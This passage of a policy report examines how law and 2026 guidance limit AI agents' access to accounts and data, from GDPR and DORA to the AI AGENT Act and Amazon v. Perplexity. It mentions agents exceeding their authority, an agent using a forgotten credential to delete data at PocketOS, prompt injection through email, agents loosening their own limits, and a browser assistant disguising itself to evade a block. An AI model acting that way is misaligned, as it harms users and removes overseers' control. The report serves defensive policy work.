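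The guidance suggests that companies limit the tools and data an agent may use for each kind of work. It also suggests that a person give approval before an agent takes an irreversible action, such as permanently deleting data, making a payment or sending a message, and before it does anything critical with credentials found in its memory. A similar check on credentials found in files might have stopped the PocketOS deletion. Approving every message is less practical for a customer service agent that sends hundreds a day, because people quickly tire of permission prompts.

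The AEPD also adopts a "Rule of 2" as a minimum standard. Without human supervision, an agent should never combine uncontrolled input, access to sensitive information, and the power to act automatically. The AEPD's example of a set-up to avoid is an agent that reads incoming email, has unrestricted access to sensitive files, and replies by itself. Parkinson and colleagues would forbid a similar combination outright. The AEPD's rule would also prohibit the household's bill agent unless somebody approved each payment.

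The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agents in January 2026. It says organisations are responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems, and warns against agents "connected to databases not needed for their tasks". The report is not formal guidance (Inside Privacy, *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*), but the ICO is also developing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Lewis Silkin, a law firm, reads data minimisation for agents as a duty to apply least privilege. In February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned that highly autonomous agents with broad access to systems can create serious security and data protection risks (Inside Privacy, *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*).

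These documents create no new duties, but they matter because a regulator will probably apply its published reading of the law when it investigates a company.

### Finance and cloud services

Financial firms have a more explicit obligation. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 21 of its technical rules, Regulation 2024/1774, requires firms to assign access on "need-to-know, need-to-use and least privilege principles". The full text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, also addresses several problems that agents raise:

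- Firms must avoid combinations of access rights that somebody could use to get around controls.
- They must grant privileged access, such as an administrator's, only when someone needs to use it or for a particular occasion.
- They must withdraw access without undue delay once it is no longer necessary.
- They must update access rights at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical functions.

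The rules don't mention AI agents, but Article 20 requires firms to identify the "natural persons and systems" that access their information, so that they can assign access under Article 21. A bank's own agent is such a system. Noyan found that many companies give an agent all the access an employee in the same role might ever need, and a bank would have trouble reconciling that practice with Article 21. For agents, the limits on privileged access are more useful than the six-month update.

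Regulation 2024/2690, which sets out the detail of the EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, has similar wording for other technology companies. The European Commission's *NIS2* (2024) lists the companies the regulation covers, including cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks. Point 11.2 of the annex, reproduced by Springlex (2024), requires them to assign and revoke access on the basis of least privilege, keep a register of access granted, and limit third parties' access "in scope and in duration".

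That last phrase probably doesn't apply whenever a customer connects an agent to a cloud service, though it would be a strong rule for agents if it did. The annex's examples of third parties are visitors, suppliers and service providers, which suggests it means people and firms that deal with the company itself, not software working for its customers. An agent provider might be covered if its service counts as cloud computing, but the duty would then concern access to the provider's systems, not to its users' bank accounts.

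New York has a comparable rule for financial companies. Section 500.7 of its cybersecurity regulation, in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, limits users' access to non-public information to what is "necessary to perform the user's job". Staff may use privileged accounts only for work that requires them, and companies must review all access at least once a year. Companies had to meet these requirements by 1 May 2025. According to JD Supra, people who change roles usually keep their old access when they gain new access, until after a few years they can reach almost everything. As staff find new uses for a company's agent, it could accumulate access in the same way. Section 500.7 does not define "job", and neither does Saltzer and Schroeder's principle.

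### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems directly, but it has less to do with access than the financial rules do. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight. The people responsible must be able to monitor a system, override it and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar (European Commission, *Article 14*). Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Neither article limits what a system may access.

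A stop button might have helped Summer Yue, but it would have been useless at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

*Article 15* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) could indirectly require narrower access. High-risk systems must resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", a fair description of prompt injection. A regulator could therefore read the article as requiring limits on an agent's tools, which David C recommends. A provider could still argue that filters and training are enough, because the article requires only measures appropriate to the circumstances.

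These articles don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the new timetable on EUR-Lex, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

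A household's bill-paying agent would almost certainly not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The amended act mentions "Agentic AI" only as an example of an emerging technology in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, and the entry gives agent providers no extra duties. Data protection law continues to apply alongside the act, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so the GDPR remains the more relevant law for most agents in Europe.

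### Health records and the Federal Trade Commission

The privacy rules under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) apply to healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle records for them. Section 164.502(b) requires them to make reasonable efforts to limit the health information they use, disclose or request to the "minimum necessary" for the purpose. A hospital must also identify which staff need which kinds of record. An agent that books its appointments probably needs names, dates and appointment types, but not the doctors' notes.

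HIPAA's minimum necessary standard does not apply when a patient authorises the disclosure, which is how a patient's own agent would normally get records, or when patients obtain their own records and pass them on. A HIPAA authorisation is a little like a well-designed access token, because it must describe the information, name the recipient and state an expiry date or event. However, the patient may write "entire medical record" and choose an expiry date years away. HIPAA generally stops protecting the records once an independent agent provider has them.

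The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a wider range of companies for unfair or deceptive practices. It brought such a case against Drizly, an alcohol delivery service. In 2018 Drizly gave an executive access to its code on GitHub for a one-day event and never withdrew it. Two years later an intruder got into the executive's account with a reused password, found credentials for Drizly's cloud systems in the code, and copied data about some 2.5 million customers. The FTC's 2023 order required Drizly to limit employees' access to customer data to what their jobs needed. It also required the chief executive personally to set up a security programme at certain companies he might later run.

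In another 2023 case, the FTC alleged that Ring, which makes home security cameras, had let every employee and hundreds of contractors view any customer's videos, whether or not their work required it. The order imposed controls on who could review recordings. Such orders bind only the companies and people they name, although others can learn from them what the FTC considers unfair. Both the Drizly and Ring cases concerned companies' careless handling of data they held about other people, and neither order restricts a customer's freedom to give someone else a full login.

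### A person's own accounts

The table sets these duties against the household in the running example, which wants to give its agent a full bank login.

| Law | Whom it binds | Limit on access | Does it restrict the household's grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 5, 25 and 32 | controllers; also processors, for security | data necessary for each purpose | not the household, possibly the agent provider |
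| DORA rules, Article 21 | financial firms | least privilege | no |
| NIS2 rules, point 11.2 | cloud, search, marketplace and similar companies | least privilege; third parties limited in scope and duration | probably not |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | mainly providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | none directly | no |
| New York, section 500.7 | financial companies operating in the state | what the user's job needs | no |
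| HIPAA, section 164.502(b) | healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors | minimum necessary | no, and a patient's authorisation lifts it for health records |
| FTC orders | the companies and people named | varies, often what a job needs | no |

Legislators wrote these rules for organisations because customers can't see or control what a bank's staff do with their data, whereas people are normally free to take risks with their own property. The AEPD likewise leaves domestic use out of its guidance on agents, but notes that such use may raise compliance questions of its own.

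That reasoning fits agents less well. The household's inbox contains messages from friends, doctors and employers, none of whom agreed to let an agent read what they wrote. The user may also know no more about what the agent does with the login than a bank customer knows about the bank's staff.

### Does data protection law already cover the agent provider?

A defender of the existing law would say that it matters little whether the household has duties, because the agent provider does. Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts people acting in the course of a "purely personal or household activity", but under Recital 18, companies that supply the means for such activities remain covered. On this view, a provider whose bill-paying agent requests access to the whole mailbox when a narrower option exists is already in breach of Article 25, even if the user has agreed to it. Under the GDPR, a person's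 consent can make the use of data lawful, but the data must still be limited to what the purpose needs. HIPAA, by contrast, drops its minimum necessary requirement once the patient has signed an authorization.

For personal data in Europe, this is a good argument, and regulators could use it more. But like the American open banking rule, it depends on how the provider describes the purpose. The ICO's list of new risks from agents includes purposes "set too broadly" in order to allow for open-ended tasks. A regulator could object that the GDPR requires specific purposes, but someone would have to bring that case and win it.

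The provider might also deny being a controller. It could argue that it only follows its user's instructions and is therefore a processor, which under the GDPR handles data on a controller's behalf and isn't subject to Article 25. The user would then be the controller, and exempt, so nobody would owe the Article 25 duty for that household's data. The provider would still have to keep the data secure under Article 32. According to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026), the two roles need specific analysis under the Spanish guidance when the agent is another company's service. A provider that decides for itself what its agent remembers, or trains models on users' messages, would find it hard to deny being a controller for those activities.

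The argument is also limited to data. Article 32 protects personal data against destruction as well as disclosure, so it could apply to an accident like the PocketOS deletion. But an agent that sends $30,000 to the wrong account may have used no more personal data than a correct payment would have required. The United States has no general federal privacy law that would restrict even the data.

### What powers of attorney show

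The law on powers of attorney does deal with people who lend out their own authority. A power of attorney is a document that authorises someone else to act for the person who signs it. American law calls the authorised person an agent, but "representative" is clearer here because the agents in this report are software. A limited power might cover the sale of one house, while a general power covers almost all the signer's property and money, much as Grant A does at the bank.

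The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a 2006 model law that about thirty US states have adopted, lets people give an agent authority to do everything they could do themselves. But under section 201, that authority doesn't include certain dangerous acts unless the document expressly grants them. These include making gifts, changing who will receive an insurance policy or pension, creating or ending a trust, and delegating the authority to somebody else. On the act's standard form, the signer has to initial each of these separately, below a warning that they could "significantly reduce your property". Unless the document says otherwise, even an express power to make gifts is capped at the annual limit on tax-free gifts, currently $19,000 for each recipient.

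Defaults like these suit agents well because they leave ordinary work alone and require a deliberate decision only for the few powers that cause most of the serious losses. The ban on delegation is the legal equivalent of the fact that OAuth tokens have no field for re-delegation. A bank could adopt similar defaults by excluding new payees, changes of address and large transfers from every agent's access unless the customer adds each one by name. The protection is imperfect, because someone who wants to exploit an elderly relative can get them to initial every line, and an agent provider could design a screen that encourages users to tick every box.

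The act is much less strict about time. A power of attorney ends when its purpose is accomplished, so a limited one lasts only as long as its task, but a general one has no expiry date unless the signer includes one. By default, it continues even after the signer loses mental capacity, since many people sign one for that situation.

Legislators could accept such long and broad grants partly because human representatives are legally required to act in good faith and within their authority, and a court can make them repay what they take. Software has no assets with which to repay anyone, and the threat of prison does not deter it. Unless the company behind an agent accepts comparable duties, software should have narrower access by default than a trusted relative.

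### When an agent exceeds its instructions

A court probably wouldn't treat the software as a representative. The *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

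Software can also make a deal that nobody intended. In 2017 a program on the Quoine cryptocurrency exchange sold ether at about 250 times the market price after a fault cut off its usual data. Quoine cancelled the trades, but Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that it had no right to cancel them. Because the program could only follow its code, the court considered what the programmer had known when writing it. That approach would be hard to apply to an agent that chooses its own steps, because no programmer would have planned the step that went wrong.

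If a court applied the rules for human representatives instead, the user could still lose. A representative who exceeds their instructions can bind the person they act for if that person's conduct gave others good reason to believe the representative had authority. Suppose the household gives its agent the full login and tells it to pay only the electricity company. The bank sees the login but not the instruction, so if the agent pays someone else, the bank can argue that it had good reason to believe the transfer was authorized.

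US rules on electronic payments lead to a similar result. Regulation E normally limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers. The limit doesn't apply to transfers by someone the consumer has given the means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person is no longer authorised. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable if that person exceeds their authority. A court would have to decide whether giving an agent a login counts as giving the login to the company that runs the agent, but a household with Grant A would start with a weak case.

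Under Grant B, the bank can read the payee and the $120 limit in the token. If it paid another account, it could hardly claim to have believed the agent had permission.

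## What do the new government rules and proposals on agents ask for?

Existing law doesn't stop the household from choosing Grant A. In 2026 several governments published documents about agents, all of which support limits on what an agent may do. Some call on whoever sets up an agent to give it as little authority as possible. Others call only for the agent to stay within the authority it has, which is easy for an agent with a full bank login. Most of the documents are only advice, and the most detailed proposal for a binding law is a bill in the US Senate.

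### Advice to organisations that deploy agents

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies published guidance telling organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies wrote it for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, not for households, and included separate advice for the developers, vendors and operators of agents.

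An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it uses agents. Each grant should cover only the resources, operations and timeframes the job needs, and the credentials should expire when the job is complete. If one part of a job needs extra rights, the agent should lose them as soon as that part is finished, as in Silverlock's design for Cloudflare. Together, these recommendations come close to defining task-bound access.

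For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend just-in-time credentials, which a system issues only when the action is due. They also want the agent to prove its identity before every privileged request, and a central service to check each request while the agent is running. To illustrate the risk, they describe a company that gives a customer support agent broad access at start-up and relies on that decision without checking later requests. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component can then use sensitive account functions and, from there, reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

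The agencies would also prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. Permission to manage an account often includes permission to loosen its limits. If the household's bank lets customers raise their daily transfer limit online, an agent with the full login could raise the limit and then send a payment that the old limit would have blocked.

The guidance combines several of these problems in a procurement scenario. A company uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust the agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits the agent's access, which is enough to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because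 a trusted agent carried out every action.

Narrower access would have prevented some of this while still letting the agent do its work. An agent that approves purchases has to read contracts but probably doesn't have to change them, so read-only access would have protected the contracts. The payments are harder to protect. Suppose the company pays 400 invoices a month, averaging $2,000 each. Standing access to the payment system exposes at least the $800,000 that normally goes out each month. A just-in-time credential for one invoice, tied to its supplier and amount, exposes only $2,000, which the attacker can't redirect. But the agent's job is to approve invoices, so if the attacker gets it to approve a false one, the system will issue a narrow credential to pay it. The company therefore also needs somebody other than the agent to confirm new suppliers. The agencies ask for human approval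 before any high-impact action.

The scenario is invented, so it illustrates the risk without showing how common it is. It also doesn't fit the agencies' own advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that followed that advice would not let an agent approve company payments, and would have little need for just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions. The agencies probably cover these cases because they expect many organisations to go further than they recommend. They also present their caution as temporary, until security practices, tests and standards mature, and suggest widening an agent's access in phases as operators learn how it behaves.

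None of this is binding. The guidance ends with a disclaimer that it is general and isn't legal advice. It could still have some indirect legal effect, because laws such as the GDPR require "appropriate" security and a regulator may use published advice to decide what was appropriate. A company that gave an agent unrestricted access to customer records after six national agencies had advised against it would find it harder to argue that its security was appropriate.

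Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It is also voluntary, and it asks organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, to limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy before deployment and to keep people accountable for what the agent does. It starts from a more permissive position than the six agencies' advice, because it asks organisations to choose suitable uses and contain the risks but doesn't confine agents to low-risk work. This approach is probably more usable for a company that has already decided to let an agent handle payments, though it leaves more to the company's judgement.

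### The unanswered question at NIST

Both sets of advice assume that an organisation can work out what an agent needs. The US standards agency NIST treats this as an open problem. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. Their paper, a draft outline of a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), recommends no answer.

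Some of its other questions concern problems that engineers have only partly solved. One is whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. Silverlock chooses the second option when he treats each run as a new agent. Another question concerns agents that combine data from several sources. The combined answer may be more sensitive than any of its parts, and the user may have no right to see it even if the agent was allowed to read each source.

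The project would begin with agents inside organisations, where the operator controls both the agent and the systems it uses. The suggested examples are agents that help staff with calendars and documents, analyse security information, or develop and deploy software. Booth and colleagues leave out agents from untrusted outside sources and say that later work could cover public-facing agents and those that individuals use. The bill-paying agent is therefore outside the project for now, although the household's bank has the harder problem because it doesn't control the agent.

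The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an entry in the programme of the identity industry conference Identiverse. Fisher and Galluzzo, two of the paper's four writers, drew on the responses for a later NIST post, *Back to the Future*. Their main conclusion is that people are repeating old mistakes with agents. People share their passwords with agents, developers give agents keys that last for months, and organisations leave those keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. They add that companies commonly run short-lived agents, but not all companies realise that the credentials should be short-lived too.

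In the post, Fisher and Galluzzo are fairly optimistic about the technical side. Tightly scoped tokens that work at only one service are already possible, and they point to rich authorisation requests as an existing remedy for coarse scopes and to DPoP as one for stolen tokens. They also mention Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development. These tokens would carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of agents and help ensure that authority shrinks at each step, which OAuth's token exchange allows but doesn't require.

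They are less confident about consumers. If an agent has a person's password, an organisation may be unable to tell the agent's requests from the person's, and work on credentials that tie an agent to its user is at an early stage. They conclude that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure way to connect an agent is also the easy way. They also warn against relying too heavily on human approval, for a reason that the studies of coding agents support. One alternative they mention is an approved "flight plan" that sets out an agent's actions in advance, so the user has fewer separate requests to consider.

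According to the post, even an agent with strictly limited authority may gain more by exploiting a weakness or, as at PocketOS, by finding and using a forgotten credential. This caution applies to every document discussed here. Narrowing an agent's grants is not enough if old keys remain where it can find them.

The project has moved slowly. Comments on the paper closed on 2 April 2026. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (which uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the paper had "AI"), announces a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources, but still lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". NCCoE now accepts feedback continuously and publishes material in stages. It plans to produce a practice guide with example systems that its engineers have built from commercial technology. The guide will be voluntary, but a working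 example of narrow access across several vendors' products would make it harder to excuse broad access on the grounds that nothing narrower was available.

### China's three classes of decision

China's Implementation Opinions on agents, issued in May 2026, sort decisions into three classes: those only the user may take, those an agent may take if the user authorises it, and those an agent may take by itself. Whatever the agent does must stay within what the user authorised.

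For the household, adding a new payee might belong in the first class, paying the $120 electricity bill in the second, and choosing search words for the inbox in the third. The protection depends on who assigns decisions to the classes. If an agent provider can put adding a payee in the second class, the user could delegate it with one tap on a consent screen, which would be impossible if a regulator or the bank put it in the first. A class of decisions that people can't delegate would be stricter than American law on powers of attorney, which still lets the signer grant the dangerous powers.

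The rule about staying within the user's authorisation addresses the overstepping that Zhang and colleagues measured, but it does not require the authorisation to be narrow. A user who tells an agent to "manage my bank account" has authorised nearly everything the bank offers, and the agent could put all of the user's savings into a bad investment without clearly breaking the rule. The first class of decisions could limit that harm, but only if it includes the actions that cause the largest losses.

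Published accounts disagree about whether Chinese companies already have to file their agents with the authorities and test them. The Opinions alone probably don't create these duties, because in China opinions usually set policy for government departments to carry out, and penalties normally depend on a law, regulation or departmental rule. However, China's 2023 measures on generative AI already require security assessments and algorithm filings for some services offered to the public, chiefly those that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company whose agent falls within those measures would have these duties regardless of the Opinions. Both accounts may therefore be partly right, and the Opinions are better read as an indication of future rules than as a complete set of rules for agents.

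### The AI AGENT Act

The American proposal goes into more detail about the relationship between a user, an agent and a platform. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051, with no co-sponsors, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Its official purpose is to promote competition and make it easier for consumers to switch between online services. The bill's main aim is to get agents onto platforms that might prefer to keep them out, and narrow access is one of its safeguards.

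The exact wording below comes from the U.S. Senate discussion draft that Warner released on 29 June. The introduced bill has the same official purpose and is also 25 pages long, so large changes seem unlikely, but individual clauses may differ. A description of the introduced bill by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) confirms most of the main provisions.

Under the draft, people could appoint a "custodial user agent" to act for them on any consumer service with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, including communications, shopping, social media and personal finance services. Gmail would qualify, but only a few of the largest banks are close to that size, so most households' banks would not have to admit an agent.

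The draft defines a custodial user agent as one the user has expressly authorised to act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". It doesn't specify how limited the scope must be. Permission to pay one electricity bill is limited in scope, and arguably so is permission to do anything in a current account, since that excludes the savings. Existing Gmail scopes that open a whole mailbox might also qualify. The requirement does rule out permission with no stated limits, and it means somebody has to write the limits down, which would help in a later dispute.

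The limit on data is firmer. An agent could collect, use or share a user's data only as "reasonably necessary to provide the services the user has delegated", and never for advertising, profiling or sale. No contract or consent could waive this duty, which makes it stricter than HIPAA's limit. But it has the same weakness as the suspended American open banking rule, because a provider that persuades people to delegate "everything in my inbox" can argue that it needs all the data there.

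The draft covers the duration of access in much less detail. It gives users an easy way to revoke access and requires a way to pass the revocation promptly to the platform, but it sets no expiry date or renewal period. An agent could therefore keep its access for years if its user forgot about it, a problem that open banking's time limits address. The draft does require agents to keep real-time records of their actions and show them to the user on request. Those records would be useful on a renewal screen if Congress added one.

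### Passing authority to another agent

The draft's rule on re-delegation fills a gap in OAuth. An agent could not transfer any of its authority to another company, or an AI system another company operates, without the user's "express, specific, and revocable" authorisation. The recipient would then owe the user all the same duties. To use another company's payment agent, the household's agent would have to ask the user for that specific permission, and a general sentence in the terms of service probably wouldn't be enough.

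It is less clear whether the rule covers a provider's own sub-agents. It restricts transfers to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity". If the last four words apply to the whole list, a provider may split a task among any number of its own agents. If they apply only to AI systems, every sub-agent needs the user's specific consent. The first reading is more practical because it spares the user repeated approval requests, and the provider remains responsible for all its agents anyway. However, it doesn't stop the provider from giving each sub-agent the full authority of the first agent.

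Davis Wright Tremaine's list of the duties in the introduced bill doesn't mention re-delegation. A summary can easily leave out a clause, so this is only weak evidence that Warner removed it.

### Access on the same terms as the user

The draft limits agents' scope, but it also gives users a right that could work against those limits. Users are entitled to have an agent manage their online interactions, purchases, content and account settings "on the same terms as a user", and the introduced bill keeps that phrase. The agent gets no more access than the user has, but the user's own access is very broad. At the household's bank, that access is roughly Grant A, with all 40 operations.

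The two provisions don't directly contradict each other, because one describes what a platform must make possible and the other describes what a particular user has granted. A user could have the right to delegate all 40 operations and choose to delegate only two. Read this way, the bill lets the user decide how broad the agent's access is, as existing law does, but gives the user a better place to record that decision.

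The conflict appears when a platform wants to make narrow access the default. Suppose a large bank bars agents from adding a payee or changing the address on an account unless the customer completes a separate check in person. Customers can do both online themselves, so an agent provider could complain that its agents aren't getting the same terms. The bank could answer that it is protecting its customers, and the draft does let platforms set reasonable security standards for agents. The extent of that power would matter a great deal, because the most useful protection in power-of-attorney law is a default of this kind.

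The FTC could settle the matter in the bank's favour. The draft allows it to set special terms for particular commercial settings, including the "authorized scope of delegated access", in light of the risks to privacy, financial security and personal safety. This provision comes closest to a rule of narrow access where the stakes are high. But the FTC "may" use this power and doesn't have to. A commission that cared mostly about competition could leave it unused, and agents would then have whatever scope their users had accepted.

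Equal terms can also make agents safer. If Railway had given software the same terms as people, it would have delayed the PocketOS deletion by 48 hours. Railway is far too small for the bill to cover, but the principle would be valuable on larger platforms. An agent that gets a user's powers under equal terms should also face the user's cooling-off periods and extra identity checks.

These provisions apply only to agents that use the new interface. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill is written for agents that come in through a separate "door" and doesn't address those that control the user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. A household could still give its agent the bank password, and the written scope, the FTC's special terms and the easy way to revoke access might then have no effect. Fisher and Galluzzo's point about the easy path applies here, because if registered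 agents face forms and limits, some users will prefer unregistered ones that simply log in.

### Registration and standards

Agent providers would have to register with the FTC before using the interface. The draft counts people who run their own agents as providers, so Summer Yue might have had to register before connecting OpenClaw to a large email service. The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves, which would make the requirement more reasonable for individuals but less useful as a check. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the introduced bill as assuming that consumers get their agents from other companies, so it is uncertain whether people who run their own would also have to register under that version.

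The draft would require NIST to identify open protocols, or publish model standards if none exist, within 180 days of the law's passage. Their purposes include credentials that are limited in scope and easy to revoke, ways to verify an agent's identity and registration, revocation in real time, and records that others can audit. The introduced bill gives NIST much the same job. Such standards could solve the problem Zehavi describes, in which every bank has its own permission fields. But the draft doesn't require platforms to adopt the standards, so the FTC would have to add that requirement in its regulations.

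The 180-day deadline for NIST's standards looks optimistic. NIST's existing project began asking for comments on 5 February 2026 and had produced no practice guide 180 days later, on 4 August. That project covers only agents inside organisations, which are easier to control. Platforms would also have to publish documentation for their interfaces within 120 days, 60 days before NIST's standards would be due. Many would probably describe the coarse scopes they already have, then face pressure from agent providers not to change them.

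In Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman makes the related criticism that the June draft depends on agents dealing with platforms and consumers in ways that protect privacy and security, and that the prerequisites for this don't yet exist. If the right of access takes effect before narrow credentials are available, the law will increase the number of agents with broad access.

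Senator Mark Warner presents the bill as a framework for "trusted" agents that act in users' best interests (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). Its duties of care and loyalty are a real advance on current law, which requires neither from most agent providers. But they would apply after an agent had received its access, and a loyal agent can still obey an instruction hidden in an email. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill leaves open who pays when this happens. The firm advises companies, whether or not the bill passes, to list every agent, credential and connection they have and apply least privilege to what the agents can do.

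### The documents compared

| Document | Whom it addresses | Limits it asks for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance, May 2026 | organisations that build, sell or run agents | only the resources, operations and time a job needs; no self-granted privileges; low-risk tasks only | advice |
| Singapore's framework, January 2026 | organisations that deploy agents | limits on tools, data and autonomy before deployment | voluntary |
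| NIST's project, since February 2026 | organisations and their technology suppliers | none yet; asks how to set least privilege for unpredictable agents | voluntary, with a practice guide planned |
| China's Implementation Opinions, May 2026 | government departments, and through them agent companies | some decisions for the user alone; other actions within what the user authorised | policy; any duty to file or test probably rests on other rules |
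| AI AGENT Act, July 2026 | agent providers and platforms with over 50 million US customers | a stated scope and a right to revoke; data reasonably necessary for the service; in the draft, specific consent to re-delegation; no expiry date | a bill, which went to a Senate committee in July 2026 |

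## Can a platform refuse or narrow an agent that the user has authorised?

The AI AGENT Act would require the largest platforms to admit agents. Unless a law like that passes, the platform decides whether narrow access is available, because only the service that checks a credential can limit it to one payment, one order or one message. Suppose the household wants its agent to buy paper towels from Amazon. Amazon could issue a credential for a single order of up to $25, charged to the saved card and delivered to the saved address. Without one, the agent has to use a browser where the user is signed in. It can then also read years of past orders, add a new address and buy a television, the shopping equivalent of Grant A.

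A platform has little reason to build a narrow credential for agents if it is free to turn them all away, but it can't insist that they use one unless it has the right to refuse those that don't.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main American case concerns Comet, a browser that the AI company Perplexity launched in July 2025. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how the two work. The browser runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages in the ordinary way. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

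Amazon wanted the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser to identify itself. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist*, by Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), Perplexity refused in August 2025, Amazon then blocked Comet, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Comet used Google Chrome's user-agent string, the label a browser sends to identify itself, so the assistant looked to Amazon like a human customer.

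Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law of 1986, and a similar California law. Both prohibit accessing a computer without authorisation. The customer had agreed to the assistant's access but Amazon had objected, so the dispute was at first about whose permission counted.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026), she found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that users' consent was not enough to authorise access once Facebook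 had expressly withdrawn its own. Her order would have kept Perplexity's agents out of the password-protected parts of Amazon and made Perplexity destroy the customer data it had obtained there. The Ninth Circuit paused the order on 16 March, the day before it was due to take effect (Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, and he added that much depended on choosing the right analogy (Stockopedia). On 4 August the court chose a different analogy and cancelled the injunction. It concluded that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers, because its servers never communicated with Amazon's. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that the assistant couldn't be the one breaking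 the law either, since it was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". This left the user as the one accessing Amazon's computers, and the user has an account and is allowed to do so.

The judges also worried that, because the statute carries criminal penalties, Amazon's reading might make customers criminally liable for helping an agent gain access against Amazon's wishes. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that they also found Amazon's evidence of cyber risk limited and thought customers would blame the assistant, not Amazon, for a worse shopping experience.

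The court limited its ruling. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The decision does not oblige Amazon to let Comet in. Amazon can keep trying to block it and can sue on other grounds. Wilson Sonsini mentions interference with property or contracts, and the federal ban on circumventing technical protections. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says Amazon might also have claims against the users themselves. A household could therefore be in breach if it lets an agent shop against the terms of service.

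Amazon asked for a new hearing before 11 judges. Its best argument, reported in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, was that a user may say only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's system then picks Amazon, presents the stored credentials and clicks through the secured pages. The user never chose to visit Amazon. This seems a fair objection to the court's reasoning when the request is vague. It would fail if the user had named the shop and the spending limit, so a provider that records narrow instructions would have a better legal defence and a safer product.

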